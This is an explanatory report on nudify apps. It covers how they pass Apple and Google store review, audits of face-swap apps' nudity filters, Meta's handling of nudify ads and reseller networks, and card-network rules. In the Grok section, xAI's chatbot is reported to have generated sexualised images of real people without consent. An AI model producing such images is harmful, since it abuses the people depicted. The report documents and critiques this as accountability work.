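American courts usually treat listing an app as publishing, so whether a nudify app stays in Apple's or Google's store depends mostly on that company's own rules and how well the company enforces them. Both companies forbid nudify apps, but outsiders keep finding dozens at a time, often by searching for a single word.

### What reviewers can see

A developer who wants to sell an app sends the store the software, a description, screenshots and answers to questions about its content. Apple and Google scan the software automatically and employ human reviewers. Both companies review the app again when the developer submits a new version.

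App store reviewers can't see much of what an AI app does. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, audited face-swap apps from both stores and read their privacy policies. According to the 98 policies that mentioned pictures of faces or data taken from them, 81 of the apps sent the pictures to a server and 17 processed them on the phone. A developer can change what the server does without submitting a new version, and the finished picture never passes through the store.

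Apple and Google keep a lot of control over an app after they approve it. They choose the search suggestions in their stores, rank the results and sell the ads that appear among them. They usually bill the customers, and they can read user reviews. They can also remove the app or close the developer's account. A removed app may keep working on phones that already have it, although Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, can disable installed apps that it classes as harmful.

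Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people", even if they are labelled as pranks. The ban does not cover apps that can do this but don't advertise it. A separate Google rule requires AI apps to prevent users from generating content that the store forbids. Apple had no such rule in early 2026, as Daffalla and colleagues point out. It relied on general bans on "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and on anything "just plain creepy". A reviewer could have rejected almost any nudify app under those bans, but Apple had not told the makers of face-swap apps to build in a nudity filter.

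### Searching the stores

For its January 2026 count, the Tech Transparency Project searched Google's and Apple's app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and also tested apps from a list that CNBC had shared. It found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Because 38 were in both, the total was 64 different apps, not the "more than 100" the group later mentioned. The testers used only free features, and for some apps that had none, they relied on the templates advertised on the home screen.

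The count included apps that put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing but do not show her naked. Developers dispute that definition. Kindroid, a companion app that refused to make a topless picture but made one in a bikini, told the group that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". The group replied, in effect, that Google also bans apps that degrade or objectify people. Turning a colleague's photo into a bikini picture can be abusive, but a clothes shop's try-on tool does much the same thing for willing customers. The group gave no separate figure for apps that produced nudity, so its total is an upper limit on how many of those it found.

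In April the Tech Transparency Project looked at how people find nudify apps. For *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, testers set up new accounts, entered seven search terms ranging from "deepnude" to "face swap", and tried the top ten results for each. Eighteen of the 46 apps that came up in Apple's store could undress women or show them scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. That is about 40% in each store, so someone looking for such a tool will easily find one. The test doesn't measure how common undressing features are among AI apps in general, because the testers chose terms likely to turn them up.

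In three of the seven searches in Apple's store, the top result was an ad for an app that could undress women. Apple sells and places all the ads in its store, so it had a second chance to check those apps. Two of the Google searches produced a row of sponsored apps that included Magic AI, whose "AI remove clothes" template invited users to upload a photo of a real person.

The search boxes also suggested new terms. When a tester typed "AI NS" into Apple's store, it suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Apple's suggestions led to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led to two. Apple's store suggested nothing for "nudify", perhaps because Apple had blocked the word, in which case it could have blocked the other terms too.

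In the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October, testers using four accounts belonging to a fictional 13-year-old boy could download 135 apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the count again included apps that add bikinis or lingerie.

Two of the accounts had parental controls that were supposed to allow only apps rated suitable for a 13-year-old, and only with a parent's approval. The Apple account could still download 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, and neither store asked for approval, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). Even if the stores had asked, a parent might have trusted the app's age rating. Google had told the testers in April that the International Age Rating Coalition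 sets the ratings in its store, but the coalition bases them on developers' answers to a questionnaire. DreamFace, which had made a video of a woman dancing topless in the January test, was rated 13 and up in Google's store and 9 and up in Apple's.

### What the $3.9 billion covers

Sherman names Grok among the apps behind the October study's revenue figure of $3.9 billion. People subscribe to Grok mainly to use a general chatbot, so its revenue is a very poor measure of how much they pay to undress people in images. The group had left Grok out of its April tally because the app refused to undress the women in the group's test pictures.

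The 64 apps found in January had earned about $1.8 million each, while the 135 found in October had earned about $29 million each. Most of the increase is probably due to broader search terms, not growth in the trade.

The figure does show that some apps with undressing features bring in significant revenue for the stores. Apple and Google lose very little when they remove a small undressing tool, but removing a popular video editor until its developer adds a filter could cost them millions of dollars in commissions. That gives them a reason to warn the developer instead.

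### Testing 155 face-swap apps

Daffalla and colleagues used a narrower definition than the Tech Transparency Project and tested more systematically. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They excluded most because the apps had no face-swap feature, offered only the developer's own templates or did not work. The remaining 155 let a user supply both pictures, which someone targeting a particular victim would need to do.

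The researchers gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures. Each pair had a clothed person's face and a nude body, and the four pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin. The researchers counted an app as unsafe if it completed all four face swaps, and 109 apps did. Another 16 completed some of them, and 30 refused them all.

Eight of the 16 partly safe apps failed only on people with dark skin, so a reviewer who tested with a single picture of a light-skinned woman would have passed them. Reface, a partly safe app with more than 100 million Android installs, put the darker-skinned man's face on a nude body. Reface's lawyer had told the Tech Transparency Project that Google investigated the app after the January report and found it "in full compliance" with its policies. Google may have examined a different version, but a brief check could easily miss a filter that fails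 for only some people.

Eighty percent of the tested apps in Apple's store were unsafe, compared with 59% in Google's. The researchers suggest that Google's rule for AI apps may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the two stores' search results contained different apps, and Google may have removed more bad ones before the test. A rule alone is not enough, since most of the tested apps in Google's store failed despite it.

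None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned nudification. Of the 106 apps with terms of service, only 17 specifically prohibited harmful uses of AI, and those apps were no safer than the rest. Popularity and privacy policies did not predict safety either. A store therefore cannot find these apps by reading what developers submit, and somebody has to try them. The audit was limited because it used one search term, left out video swaps, and relied on AI-generated pictures, which some filters might treat differently from real photographs.

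### Apps that advertise undressing

Apps that openly offer to undress people should be the easiest to catch. Magic AI's template and BAfter's "One-Click Undress" tool were visible to anyone who opened the apps. A reviewer could find such a feature in a few minutes, with little risk of mistaking an ordinary photo editor for a nudify app. App store staff could also run the Tech Transparency Project's searches every day at almost no cost.

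Some developers advertise an app's harmful uses only outside the store. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes face-swap apps that look harmless in Apple's store but advertise nude images on platforms Apple doesn't control. Ding and colleagues cite a similar case reported by Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, in which DeepSwap was available in both stores while the deepfake site MrDeepFakes featured it at the top of its pages. To catch these apps, a reviewer would have to look up the developer's website and ads. That takes more time than opening the app but much less than testing every feature.

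### Dual-use apps without safeguards

If a face-swap app never mentions nudity, a store has to test it to find out whether it makes nude images. About half of the 155 apps in the audit required payment, and judging by the average prices, the researchers spent roughly $440 in total. A store can demand free access for its reviewers, so its main cost would be labour. If each test took an hour, one person could test 420 apps in under 11 weeks. The stores would also have to test image and video generators and repeat the tests after updates, but Apple and Google could easily afford a team for that.

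Daffalla and colleagues recommend periodically testing a sample of AI image apps, using AI-generated nude pictures so that no real person is involved. They also want legislators to protect people who test in good faith, since handling this material could be legally risky.

Many developers would probably fix the problem if a store asked. In the January test, an app named AI Dress Up blurred a nude image but let the user tap to see it. When the testers contacted Bizo Mobile, the app's Polish developer, it released an updated Android version with stronger filters the same day it replied. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart all produced nudity in January. Their Google Play versions no longer did when the group retested them for its April report, though they still made bikini pictures. These changes followed publicity, so they don't show what a private request from a store reviewer would achieve.

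Eric Zeng, one of the researchers behind the face-swap audit, told Indicator that the underlying AI models were not designed to avoid making such images, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. A developer who buys access to someone else's model may not know what it can do. The Tokyo developer of an iPhone app then called Uncensored AI, which used Grok to generate images, said it "had no idea" Grok could produce such extreme content. Testing the app before approval would have revealed this.

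### Apps that change after approval

Disguised apps are much harder to catch. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a researcher who examined some of the apps in a network of more than 400 apps and websites. When a customer downloaded one, it contacted a server that controlled whether the explicit version appeared. One apparent trigger was arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms. A reviewer who opened the app normally might see a language course or a fitness coach.

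To catch such an app, a tester would have to act like a customer and follow the ad from an ordinary phone some time after approval, then repeat the test from different countries and accounts. The testing would never end, and the operators could learn to recognise the testers. Tsai, who writes about Apple software, thinks app review can only punish this kind of deception afterwards, not prevent it.

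Customer reviews are a cheaper way to spot these apps, because operators have to show customers the explicit version to make money. Several BAfter users had complained in Google Play reviews about sexual images of children. A store could search reviews for words such as "undress" and have a person test the apps it finds. Operators could post fake reviews in response, but they could not easily stop angry customers from writing real ones.

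Apple can also close the accounts of developers who deceive it. But Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's app review, says the company closed the account of one AI photo developer without identifying the app, version or date at issue. Without those details, a developer cannot tell what to correct or how to appeal.

### Grok

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, posed a different problem because millions of people used it for ordinary purposes. When it began posting sexualised pictures of real people to X in late December 2025, Apple and Google were distributing both the Grok and X apps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* covers about 50,000 conversations on X in which people asked Grok for images. Roughly 1,500 of them, or about 3%, produced a nonconsensual intimate image, and the abuse continued throughout the study. The paper defines such images broadly, and the most common request was to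 make someone's appearance more revealing.

Those figures could support arguments for or against removing Grok. The other 97% of the conversations had nothing to do with nonconsensual imagery, so removal would have taken a popular tool away from people who had done nothing wrong. But 3% of a very large number of conversations can involve more abuse than a small undressing app ever produces.

In January 2026, Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. A coalition of women's groups and other campaigners made the same demand. X first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers and later said it would stop the chatbot from putting real people in bikinis and other revealing clothes. Apple and Google kept both apps in their stores. In April, Apple reportedly threatened xAI with Grok's removal (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple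 verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*).

The pressure on xAI seems to have had some effect. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps for its April report, both blocked requests to undress women in uploaded photos. It is hard to say how much the stores contributed, because regulators in Britain, the EU and California had also opened investigations and xAI faced lawsuits. Meanwhile, Uncensored AI used Grok to make a topless picture for the same testers. Removing Grok's own app would not have stopped xAI from selling image generation to other developers.

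The lawsuits concern what xAI owes the people pictured. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in January over sexual images that Grok made of her. A judgment against xAI would not settle whether Apple or Google should have removed Grok from their app stores.

Campaigners object that the stores treated Grok more gently than its smaller competitors. Apple removed 27 apps within days of receiving the January list but left Grok in place at the height of the scandal. Apple had a legal reason for caution, because xAI had been suing it since August 2025, alleging that it favoured ChatGPT in the App Store. When testers searched Apple's store for "nudify" in January, Grok was the first unpaid result. Apple could still have changed that result, or refused to process new subscriptions until xAI fixed the problem, without taking the app away from existing users. Both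 stores still offered Grok in early December 2026.

### Apple's October rules

Apple revised its App Store guidelines on 16 October 2026. The change followed a year of reports about harmful apps, including the Tech Transparency Project's January and April investigations (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Apple said its existing rules already prohibited nudify apps and hidden features.

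Apple's App Store guideline 1.2, which covers apps where users create or share content, now names nonconsensual intimate imagery and explicitly covers AI tools. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Apple's announcement was stricter than the guideline. Apple announced that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" such images, but the guideline lists them among the "particular challenges" of these apps and requires the same four safeguards as before: developers must filter objectionable material, let people report it, let them block abusive users, and publish contact details. Developers who fail to provide adequate safeguards, or to fix violations after notice, "may be considered" in breach of Apple's code of conduct.

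Part of this was already in force. In June, Apple had told developers to remove user content that broke the guidelines or face penalties up to removal of the app, according to ConductAtlas (2026). For face-swap apps, the filter requirement is probably the most useful part, provided Apple tests whether the filter works.

Under Apple's guideline 2.5.19, developers who show reviewers one purpose for an app and reveal another after approval can lose the app and their place in Apple's developer programme. Apple also said it would block apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children from alternative distribution, which lets iPhone users in some countries install apps from other stores and websites. That would stop apps that undress children in photos from being distributed this way, but it would not clearly cover an app whose users target only adults.

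There is little evidence yet on whether the new rules work. About two weeks after they appeared, Apple removed 19 disguised apps, but only once an outside investigation had exposed them, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports. The apps' operators had been publishing for about a year, so the apps' presence in the store is better evidence of how Apple's earlier reviews performed than of how the new rules do. The best test would be to repeat the face-swap audit with the same pictures and see whether the share of unsafe apps in Apple's store has fallen from 80%. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have done this.

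### Who finds the apps

Nearly all the nudify removals that became public in 2026 followed a report from outside the companies.

| When | Who reported the apps | Apps removed |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | Apple 27, Google 31 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | Apple 3, Google 5 |
| November | WIRED | Apple 19 |

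The January figures vary slightly between sources. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps, while Android Authority reported 25. The stores sometimes made different decisions about the same app. Apple removed DreamFace after the January report, but Google Play still carried it.

Responding to the April study, Google spokesperson Dan Jackson said that the company investigates violations when they are reported and takes "appropriate action". Apple declined to comment. Neither company answered the Tech Transparency Project's questions about how the apps had passed review or what it did with the apps' earnings.

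This record is biased, however, because journalists know about the apps they report to the stores but rarely hear about those the stores reject. Apple said in October that over the previous year it had stopped more than 150,000 apps with security problems and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. It did not say how many were connected to nudification. Daffalla and colleagues found that 43 of their 420 apps had disappeared from their original addresses before testing. The stores may have removed some of these on their own initiative, but developers can also withdraw an app or move its listing.

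The harmful apps that Apple and Google missed are better evidence of how well they screen their stores than the number they removed. The Tech Transparency Project found many of the apps with obvious search terms, and Apple and Google had sold ads for some of those apps. Both companies can see which apps come up for "undress", which of those make money and what customers write about them. The Tech Transparency Project had to work from outside the companies, used mostly free features and published its studies months apart. An app that charges before it shows anything, avoids obvious search terms and attracts few complaints could stay on sale for years unless the store tests it.

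## Can ad platforms stop the advertising?

A developer who hides an app's purpose from Apple and Google still has to tell customers what it does, often through an ad. Meta has sold many of those ads. Since 2025 it has sued an advertiser, built software to detect the ads and warned other companies, but outside researchers keep finding thousands of new ones.

### How an ad reaches a phone

To advertise on Facebook or Instagram, a business needs a Facebook page and an ad account with a way to pay. It submits a picture or video, some text and a link, then chooses an audience and a budget. Meta reviews the ad before showing it, mostly with software. Approved ads compete in an automated auction whenever a suitable user opens the app. The result depends partly on the bid and on how likely the user is to respond, so the auction tends to show an ad for an undressing app to people who install such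 apps. Meta charges as it delivers the ad, so if it removes the ad on the third day, it has normally earned money for the first two.

Most businesses can open an ad account themselves, but Chinese advertisers usually go through resellers such as GatherOne. The Tech Transparency Project, citing Reuters, reports that Meta lets these resellers share their accounts with smaller agencies, so there can be two companies between an app developer and Meta.

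Outsiders can check the results in Meta's ad library, which Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* describes as a catalogue of the ads running across its platforms. For ads shown in Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep each ad on file for a year after it last ran, along with who advertised, who paid, how the ad was targeted and how many people it reached. A researcher can search for wording that nudify services use, follow an ad's link, test the app and look up the same page's other ads.

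Meta's ad library marks ads that Meta removed for breaking its rules, but it doesn't show whether Meta removed them before they finished running. It also doesn't give the price of ordinary commercial ads. Outside Europe, most such ads drop out of the library when they stop running, so an ad shown only to Americans for two days may leave nothing for an auditor to find.

### The CrushAI lawsuit and Lantern

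CrushAI, also called Crushmate, was an early test of whether Meta could keep out an advertiser it knew about. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* described how the service got around removals. Its operators created Facebook pages with AI-generated profile pictures of ordinary-looking people, then bought ads for new web addresses that redirected to the same site.

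Meta sued the service's maker, Joy Timeline HK Limited, in Hong Kong on 12 June 2025 to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. According to a CNN report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules*, Meta alleged in its complaint that the company had run more than 87,000 ads in breach of Meta's rules. CNN also reported that the company had used at least 170 business accounts. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome by early December 2026. Even if Meta won completely, the ruling would bind only Joy Timeline, and Meta would still have to identify the company if it advertised under another name.

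Meta said in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025), published the same day, that some advertisers used harmless pictures to avoid its nudity detector and others replaced blocked domains with new ones. The company said it had built software to spot nudify ads that contained no nudity, was using matching tools to find copies, and had broken up four networks of accounts since the start of the year.

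Between late March and mid-June 2025, Meta shared more than 3,800 links to nudify apps and sites with other companies through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual abuse online. Members use Lantern to exchange warning signs, and each decides what to do with them. Google was one of Lantern's first members, so a company that sold an ad for an app could in principle use the programme to warn the store that listed it. Nobody has published figures on how many apps or sites other companies removed because of Meta's links.

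In a second round of enforcement in September 2025, Meta sent cease-and-desist notices to 46 companies and removed more than 5,000 ads and 96 ad accounts linked to them, according to AdNews' *Meta blocks Nudify apps* (2025).

### Indicator's audits

Indicator has checked Meta's claims against its ad library several times. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in 2025. At least 4,431 had appeared since 4 December, promoting 13 websites and six apps. Some of the services never delivered the promised nudes, so some of the ads defrauded customers.

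The 25,000 ads are less than a third of the number Meta attributed to CrushAI's maker alone. The complaint may cover a longer period, but the gap suggests that Meta can trace far more of an operator's ads than outsiders can.

In September 2026, Indicator reported another 11,336 ads since February. The ads had reached millions of users. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but not the other 1,616. The monthly average was somewhat lower in 2026 than in 2025. Meta may have blocked more ads, or Indicator's searches may have found a smaller share of them.

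At least 5,909 of the ads, or 52%, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already written about and reported to Meta. Although a new domain with an innocent picture is difficult to catch, domains on a list Meta already has should be easy, since a computer can check each link against the list before the ad runs. Meta replied that criminals were changing their tactics to get around its moderation and that it would review the ads in the sample.

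### GatherOne

The Tech Transparency Project's July 2026 investigation of the reseller GatherOne tested whether Meta was stricter with a business partner. The group found 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne or its Hong Kong affiliate as advertiser and payer. The pages had run 30,800 ads in the EU for face-swap and other AI apps. The group confirmed that 43 of them had run more than 7,600 ads for apps that could nudify women. As in its app store tests, it counted bikini pictures as nudification. It may have missed other apps because it again tried only free features and some apps had left the stores.

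Meta had removed at least one ad from 179 of the 210 pages (85%), but at least two dozen of those pages kept advertising afterwards. On one of them, Meta took down an ad under its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. That ad had stopped running on 1 February, and the page ran another 340 ads after that date. The app the page promoted disappeared from Google Play in May, before the investigators could test it.

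GatherOne says it places more than 30,000 ads a month, so the 7,600 were a small part of its business. At a Meta event in Hong Kong in January 2026, it received four awards for its performance. After the report, Meta told Bloomberg that advertisers who break its rules risk cancelled ads, financial penalties and closed accounts. Meta did not announce imposing any of these on GatherOne, and GatherOne promised a "comprehensive compliance upgrade".

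Indicator looked for similar names and could connect only about 40 of its 11,336 ads to GatherOne. The two groups may have studied mostly different parts of the trade, since Indicator's September count covered ads for websites and the GatherOne ads promoted apps.

### Ads containing child abuse material

Most of the 332 ads behind San Francisco's September 2026 letter to Meta showed an AI-altered photograph of a child, according to *TTP Report* (2026), a press release from Campaign for Accountability, the Tech Transparency Project's parent organisation. One victim was a young member of a European royal family, and that ad was aimed at adult men. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) adds that other pictures came from a popular preteen girl's Instagram profile.

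The ads reached more than 29,000 users, according to OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident database. That is an average of about 90 people per ad. Advertisers may have been testing many versions with small budgets, or Meta may have stopped some early. Even at that low average, Meta was in effect being paid to circulate the children's pictures.

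Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that Meta's Chinese advertising partners, including a state-controlled company, placed several of the 332 ads. That is too few to blame these resellers for most of the problem, but it shows that ads placed by an approved agency had not necessarily been checked competently.

### Advertised by Design

In November 2026 the European research group AI Forensics published *Advertised by Design*, the study behind WIRED's exposure of disguised apps that month. Its researcher Paul Bouchaud and colleagues began by analysing an Android app that offered hairstyles and outfit changes, looking at its code and the outside services it contacted. According to a Taiwanese news report, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), people who installed the app from its Google Play listing saw only those tools, but a Meta ad could open a web page inside the app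 for making sexual images.

The researchers then used configuration data from related websites to trace connections between apps, and identified 444 linked apps, not necessarily all on sale at the same time. On 11 September 2026, 27 were still in Google Play and 21 in Apple's store. The rest had gone or were not available there, which suggests that the operators expected to lose listings and kept replacing them. The researchers did not test all 444 for sexual features, so the figure is a better measure of the network's size than of the number of proven nudify apps.

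AI Forensics estimated the network's advertising by searching Meta's ad library for ads whose wording and other features fitted the network's pattern. It found more than 84,000 since 1 January. Meta's count was far smaller. WIRED gave the company more than 400 domains associated with the network, and Meta said it had found more than 3,000 ads linked to them, most of which it had already removed.

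| | AI Forensics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Ads found | More than 84,000 | More than 3,000 |
| How they were matched | Wording and other features of the ads | Links to more than 400 domains |
| Most likely to miss | Ads with new wording | Ads that link to a store listing instead of a website |
| Most likely to include wrongly | Similar ads from unrelated advertisers | Ads for harmless pages on the same domains |

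The difference in matching could explain much of the gap, because an ad that sends people straight to Google Play may not contain any of the 400 domains. The two may also have counted copies differently, since an advertiser can run one video under many entries in the library. Without a shared list of ads, nobody outside Meta can tell how much each factor contributed.

Meta's other figures suggest that its count of 3,000 ads is too low for the whole network. The company said it had acted against 11,600 ad accounts linked to the domains, which would mean about one ad for every four accounts. Operators may keep spare accounts for when Meta closes the active ones, but they would need far more spare accounts than active ones. With 84,000 ads, the average would be about seven per account.

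WIRED also found apparent links between the network and KeLing Technology Limited, a Hong Kong company. Meta said it had banned KeLing from advertising in 2025 but that the company had kept trying by other means. After WIRED's enquiry, Meta blocked 209 apps from advertising. Apple said these apps had met its rules when it approved them. It now expressly bans apps that change their purpose after review. Meta was selling the ads, so it could have tested the full route from ad to app at any time.

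### The senators' letters

On 18 November, Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to the companies about these findings. In the letter to Meta, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), they ask why a network apparently tied to a banned advertiser could operate for most of a year, and why Meta counted only a fraction of the ads that researchers had found. They also ask when Meta first realised that developers were using its ads to unlock features hidden from app stores.

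Some of their requests would produce evidence that no audit can. They ask how many nudify ads Meta rejected, removed or restricted each year from 2022 to 2026, and how often it acted without an outside report. They also ask whether Meta had already flagged any of the network's apps or domains through Lantern. If Meta had told Google about them, the next question would be what Google did in response. If it had not, Lantern missed the kind of connection it was meant to reveal.

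The senators did not ask in their letter how much Meta earned from the ads. They requested answers by 9 December, and no reply was public as of 5 December.

### Google and TikTok

Google also sells ads for these services despite its own rules. 404 Media reports that in 2024 Google displayed promoted results for searches such as "undress apps". That May, Google expressly banned ads for services that make deepfake pornography. Two years later, the Tech Transparency Project still found sponsored nudify apps in Google Play's search results. Google asks many advertisers to verify their identity and publishes the verified names. But its ad archive lets people search by advertiser or website, not by the words in an ad, so an auditor has to know who is advertising before looking.

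No comparable audit of nudify ads on TikTok appears to exist. TikTok blocked searches for "undress" in late 2023, after researchers drew attention to the trade in nudify apps. In 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's ad library lacked required information about the ads, who paid for them and whom they targeted. TikTok then made binding commitments to improve the library. A lack of reported nudify ads on TikTok could therefore reflect stricter review, fewer such advertisers or a library that was hard to search. Meta's record may look worse than its competitors' partly because its ad library is easier to use.

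In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, traced more than 5.7 million visits to sites and apps with nudify tools back to mainstream social media. Google's YouTube accounted for 1.82 million, X for 1.3 million, Reddit for 691,000 and Facebook for 464,000. TikTok was not among the main sources. The visits could have come from ordinary videos and comments as well as ads, so the figures do not show which platforms review ads best. They do show that Meta is not the only large company sending people to these tools.

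### Evasion or revenue

Meta says the ads continue because advertisers make money from them and change tactics to evade the company whenever it catches them. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta has the technology to stop the ads before they run but would lose the revenue from tens of thousands of ads if it did.

The network that AI Forensics exposed fits Meta's explanation well, because its operators used thousands of accounts and disguised both the apps and their owners. But other ads were easy to detect. Greece Fact Check's *From Facebook to Google Play* (2026) found Facebook ads for AI apps with visible nudity or even pornography. ISD found more than 600 identical nudify ads shown to British users between April and July 2025, although some probably ran before Meta's new matching tools were working. In an earlier test, AI Forensics took images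 from pornographic ads that Meta had approved and uploaded them as ordinary posts, which Meta removed. Meta's software could recognise the nudity, but the company applied it differently to ads and posts.

Revenue from nudify ads alone probably doesn't explain why Meta fails to stop them. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, ten million views would bring in $100,000, a trivial sum for Meta. Revenue is a more plausible motive if checks strict enough to stop these ads would also delay or turn away thousands of other advertisers. Citing internal documents, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta attributed about 19% of its 2024 China revenue, or more than $3 billion, to ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta also exempted its Chinese resellers' accounts from immediate action when its automated systems flagged their ads.

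According to the same documents, a Meta team focused on China cut the share of revenue from banned ads to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then paused the team's work after what the documents called a follow-up from Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had wanted stronger action against scams everywhere. If the figures are right, Meta could halve the share when it tried, and advertisers did not adapt fast enough to prevent it. Most of the banned ads were not for nudify apps, so the result may not fully apply to them.

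Neglect is also possible. A company may fail to check ads against a list of reported domains because nobody has connected the list to the ad review system. Internal records could separate these explanations. If evasion is the main cause, most of the ads should have passed review without a warning, and known domains should rarely reappear. If revenue is the main cause, Meta's software should often have flagged ads that staff or company policy then let run, especially for large customers and resellers. Researchers could test part of this themselves by submitting the same harmless but rule-breaking ad directly and through several resellers. A court or regulator could demand the two most important figures: how long Meta took to act after its first warning and how much the advertiser spent in that time.

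### How much the ads matter

Blocking the ads would hurt some nudify services much more than others. Ads and social media together brought the ten busiest websites in ISD's study only 6.3% of their visits. More than half came from people who went directly to the site, and another quarter from unpaid search results. CrushAI, by contrast, got about 90% of its traffic from Meta in early 2025. Without ads, a new site may not attract enough customers, though a well-known one can survive.

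ISD's percentages leave out app downloads, which may depend more on ads. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that a handful of the apps in the GatherOne investigation had more than 2.5 million downloads, but that it is unclear how many came from ads. Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University who surveyed teenagers, said that many already know how to reach the tools through messaging apps or websites, so action by social networks and app stores may have a limited effect. Stopping the ads would deter those teenagers less than people who would never have thought of using AI to undress a classmate until they saw an ad.

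### Remedies for advertising

Refusing ads from repeat offenders would be the cheapest improvement. Meta could reject any ad whose link or app matches one it has already found in breach, and freeze every account run by the same people while it investigates. In Indicator's 2026 sample, a working block on reported domains and publishers would have stopped up to 52% of the ads. The reduction would have been smaller in practice, because some advertisers would have bought new domains. A block on an app is harder to evade than a block on a web address, because the developer would have to get a replacement app through a store's review.

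Identity checks make it harder for banned advertisers to return under a new name. When a reseller places the ads, the platform has to verify the reseller's client as well. The EU disclosures that exposed GatherOne listed the agency as both advertiser and payer, so they didn't show who owned the apps. A better rule would require the reseller to name the developer, and the developer to prove that it controls the app's store listing. Reuters has reported on internal Meta documents showing that scam ads fell sharply in Taiwan after the government required advertisers to verify their identity, but that some of the blocked ads then ran in other countries. Verification in one country would probably have the same effect on nudify ads. Advertisers can also get around the checks by using shell companies or renting someone else's verified account.

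Penalties for resellers would give someone closer to the developer a reason to check the app. Meta could fine a reseller for each confirmed violation, end any exemption from automatic enforcement and suspend the reseller if its violation rate stayed high. Basing penalties on a fixed number of violations would be unfair to the biggest resellers, so they should depend on the share of ads that break the rules and the seriousness of the violations. Resellers might respond by dropping every AI photo app, including harmless ones. Letting an app advertise again once it passes a test would reduce that risk.

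Making ad platforms give up the revenue from these ads would have almost no effect by itself. At $10 per thousand views, Meta would have earned about $290 from the 332 ads with apparent child abuse material if each of the 29,000 users had seen one ad once. A useful law would need to set a minimum penalty per ad, or a penalty that is a multiple of all the revenue from an advertiser the platform kept serving after a warning. In the United States, Congress might also have to create an exception to Section 230.

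European lawmakers agreed on a different measure for financial fraud in November 2025. Under the new rules, an online platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it may have to reimburse banks that refund the victims. A scam victim's loss appears on a bank statement, but a legislature applying a similar rule to nudified pictures would have to set the amount itself and decide how to compensate victims who cannot show which ad brought the customer to the app.

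## Does cutting off payments reduce abuse?

The operator of a nudify site earns nothing until users pay. Campaigners who want banks and card networks to refuse these sites hope that operators who can't take cards will give up. Some might close, while others might stay open with higher costs and fewer customers, or switch to another payment method and sell as many pictures as before. Researchers have seen each of these outcomes in related trades. The evidence on nudify sites is less direct, because nobody appears to have counted the pictures made before and after a site lost its card payments.

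### How a merchant loses its card payments

Mastercard deals with illegal merchants mainly through its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation programme, set out in its *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025). Mastercard investigates the merchant and requires the acquirer to respond. It can then charge the acquirer a "noncompliance assessment", effectively a fine. Acquirers can qualify for a smaller fine by joining a merchant monitoring programme, so they have a reason to look for problems before Mastercard does. An acquirer will usually close the merchant's account and pass the fine on if it can.

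A merchant that loses its account may struggle to open another. Acquirers that drop a merchant for serious violations must report it to MATCH, a database Mastercard runs, and other acquirers must check the database before they sign up a merchant. Entries include the owners' names and normally last five years. Other acquirers are allowed to accept a listed merchant, but most will refuse. An operator can get around the list by applying through a new company with someone else named as the owner.

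Adult sites face extra rules. In April 2021, Mastercard's *Protecting our network, protecting you* announced a requirement for banks to certify that each seller of adult content could block and remove illegal material. Sellers must get documented consent, verify the age and identity of everyone depicted, and review content before publishing it. They also need a process for complaints and appeals, according to The Logic's *Mastercard now requires merchants to show ‘documented consent’ for adult content*. Visa later adopted similar rules for sites where users upload or generate content, the British anti-censorship website Melon Farmers (2023) reports.

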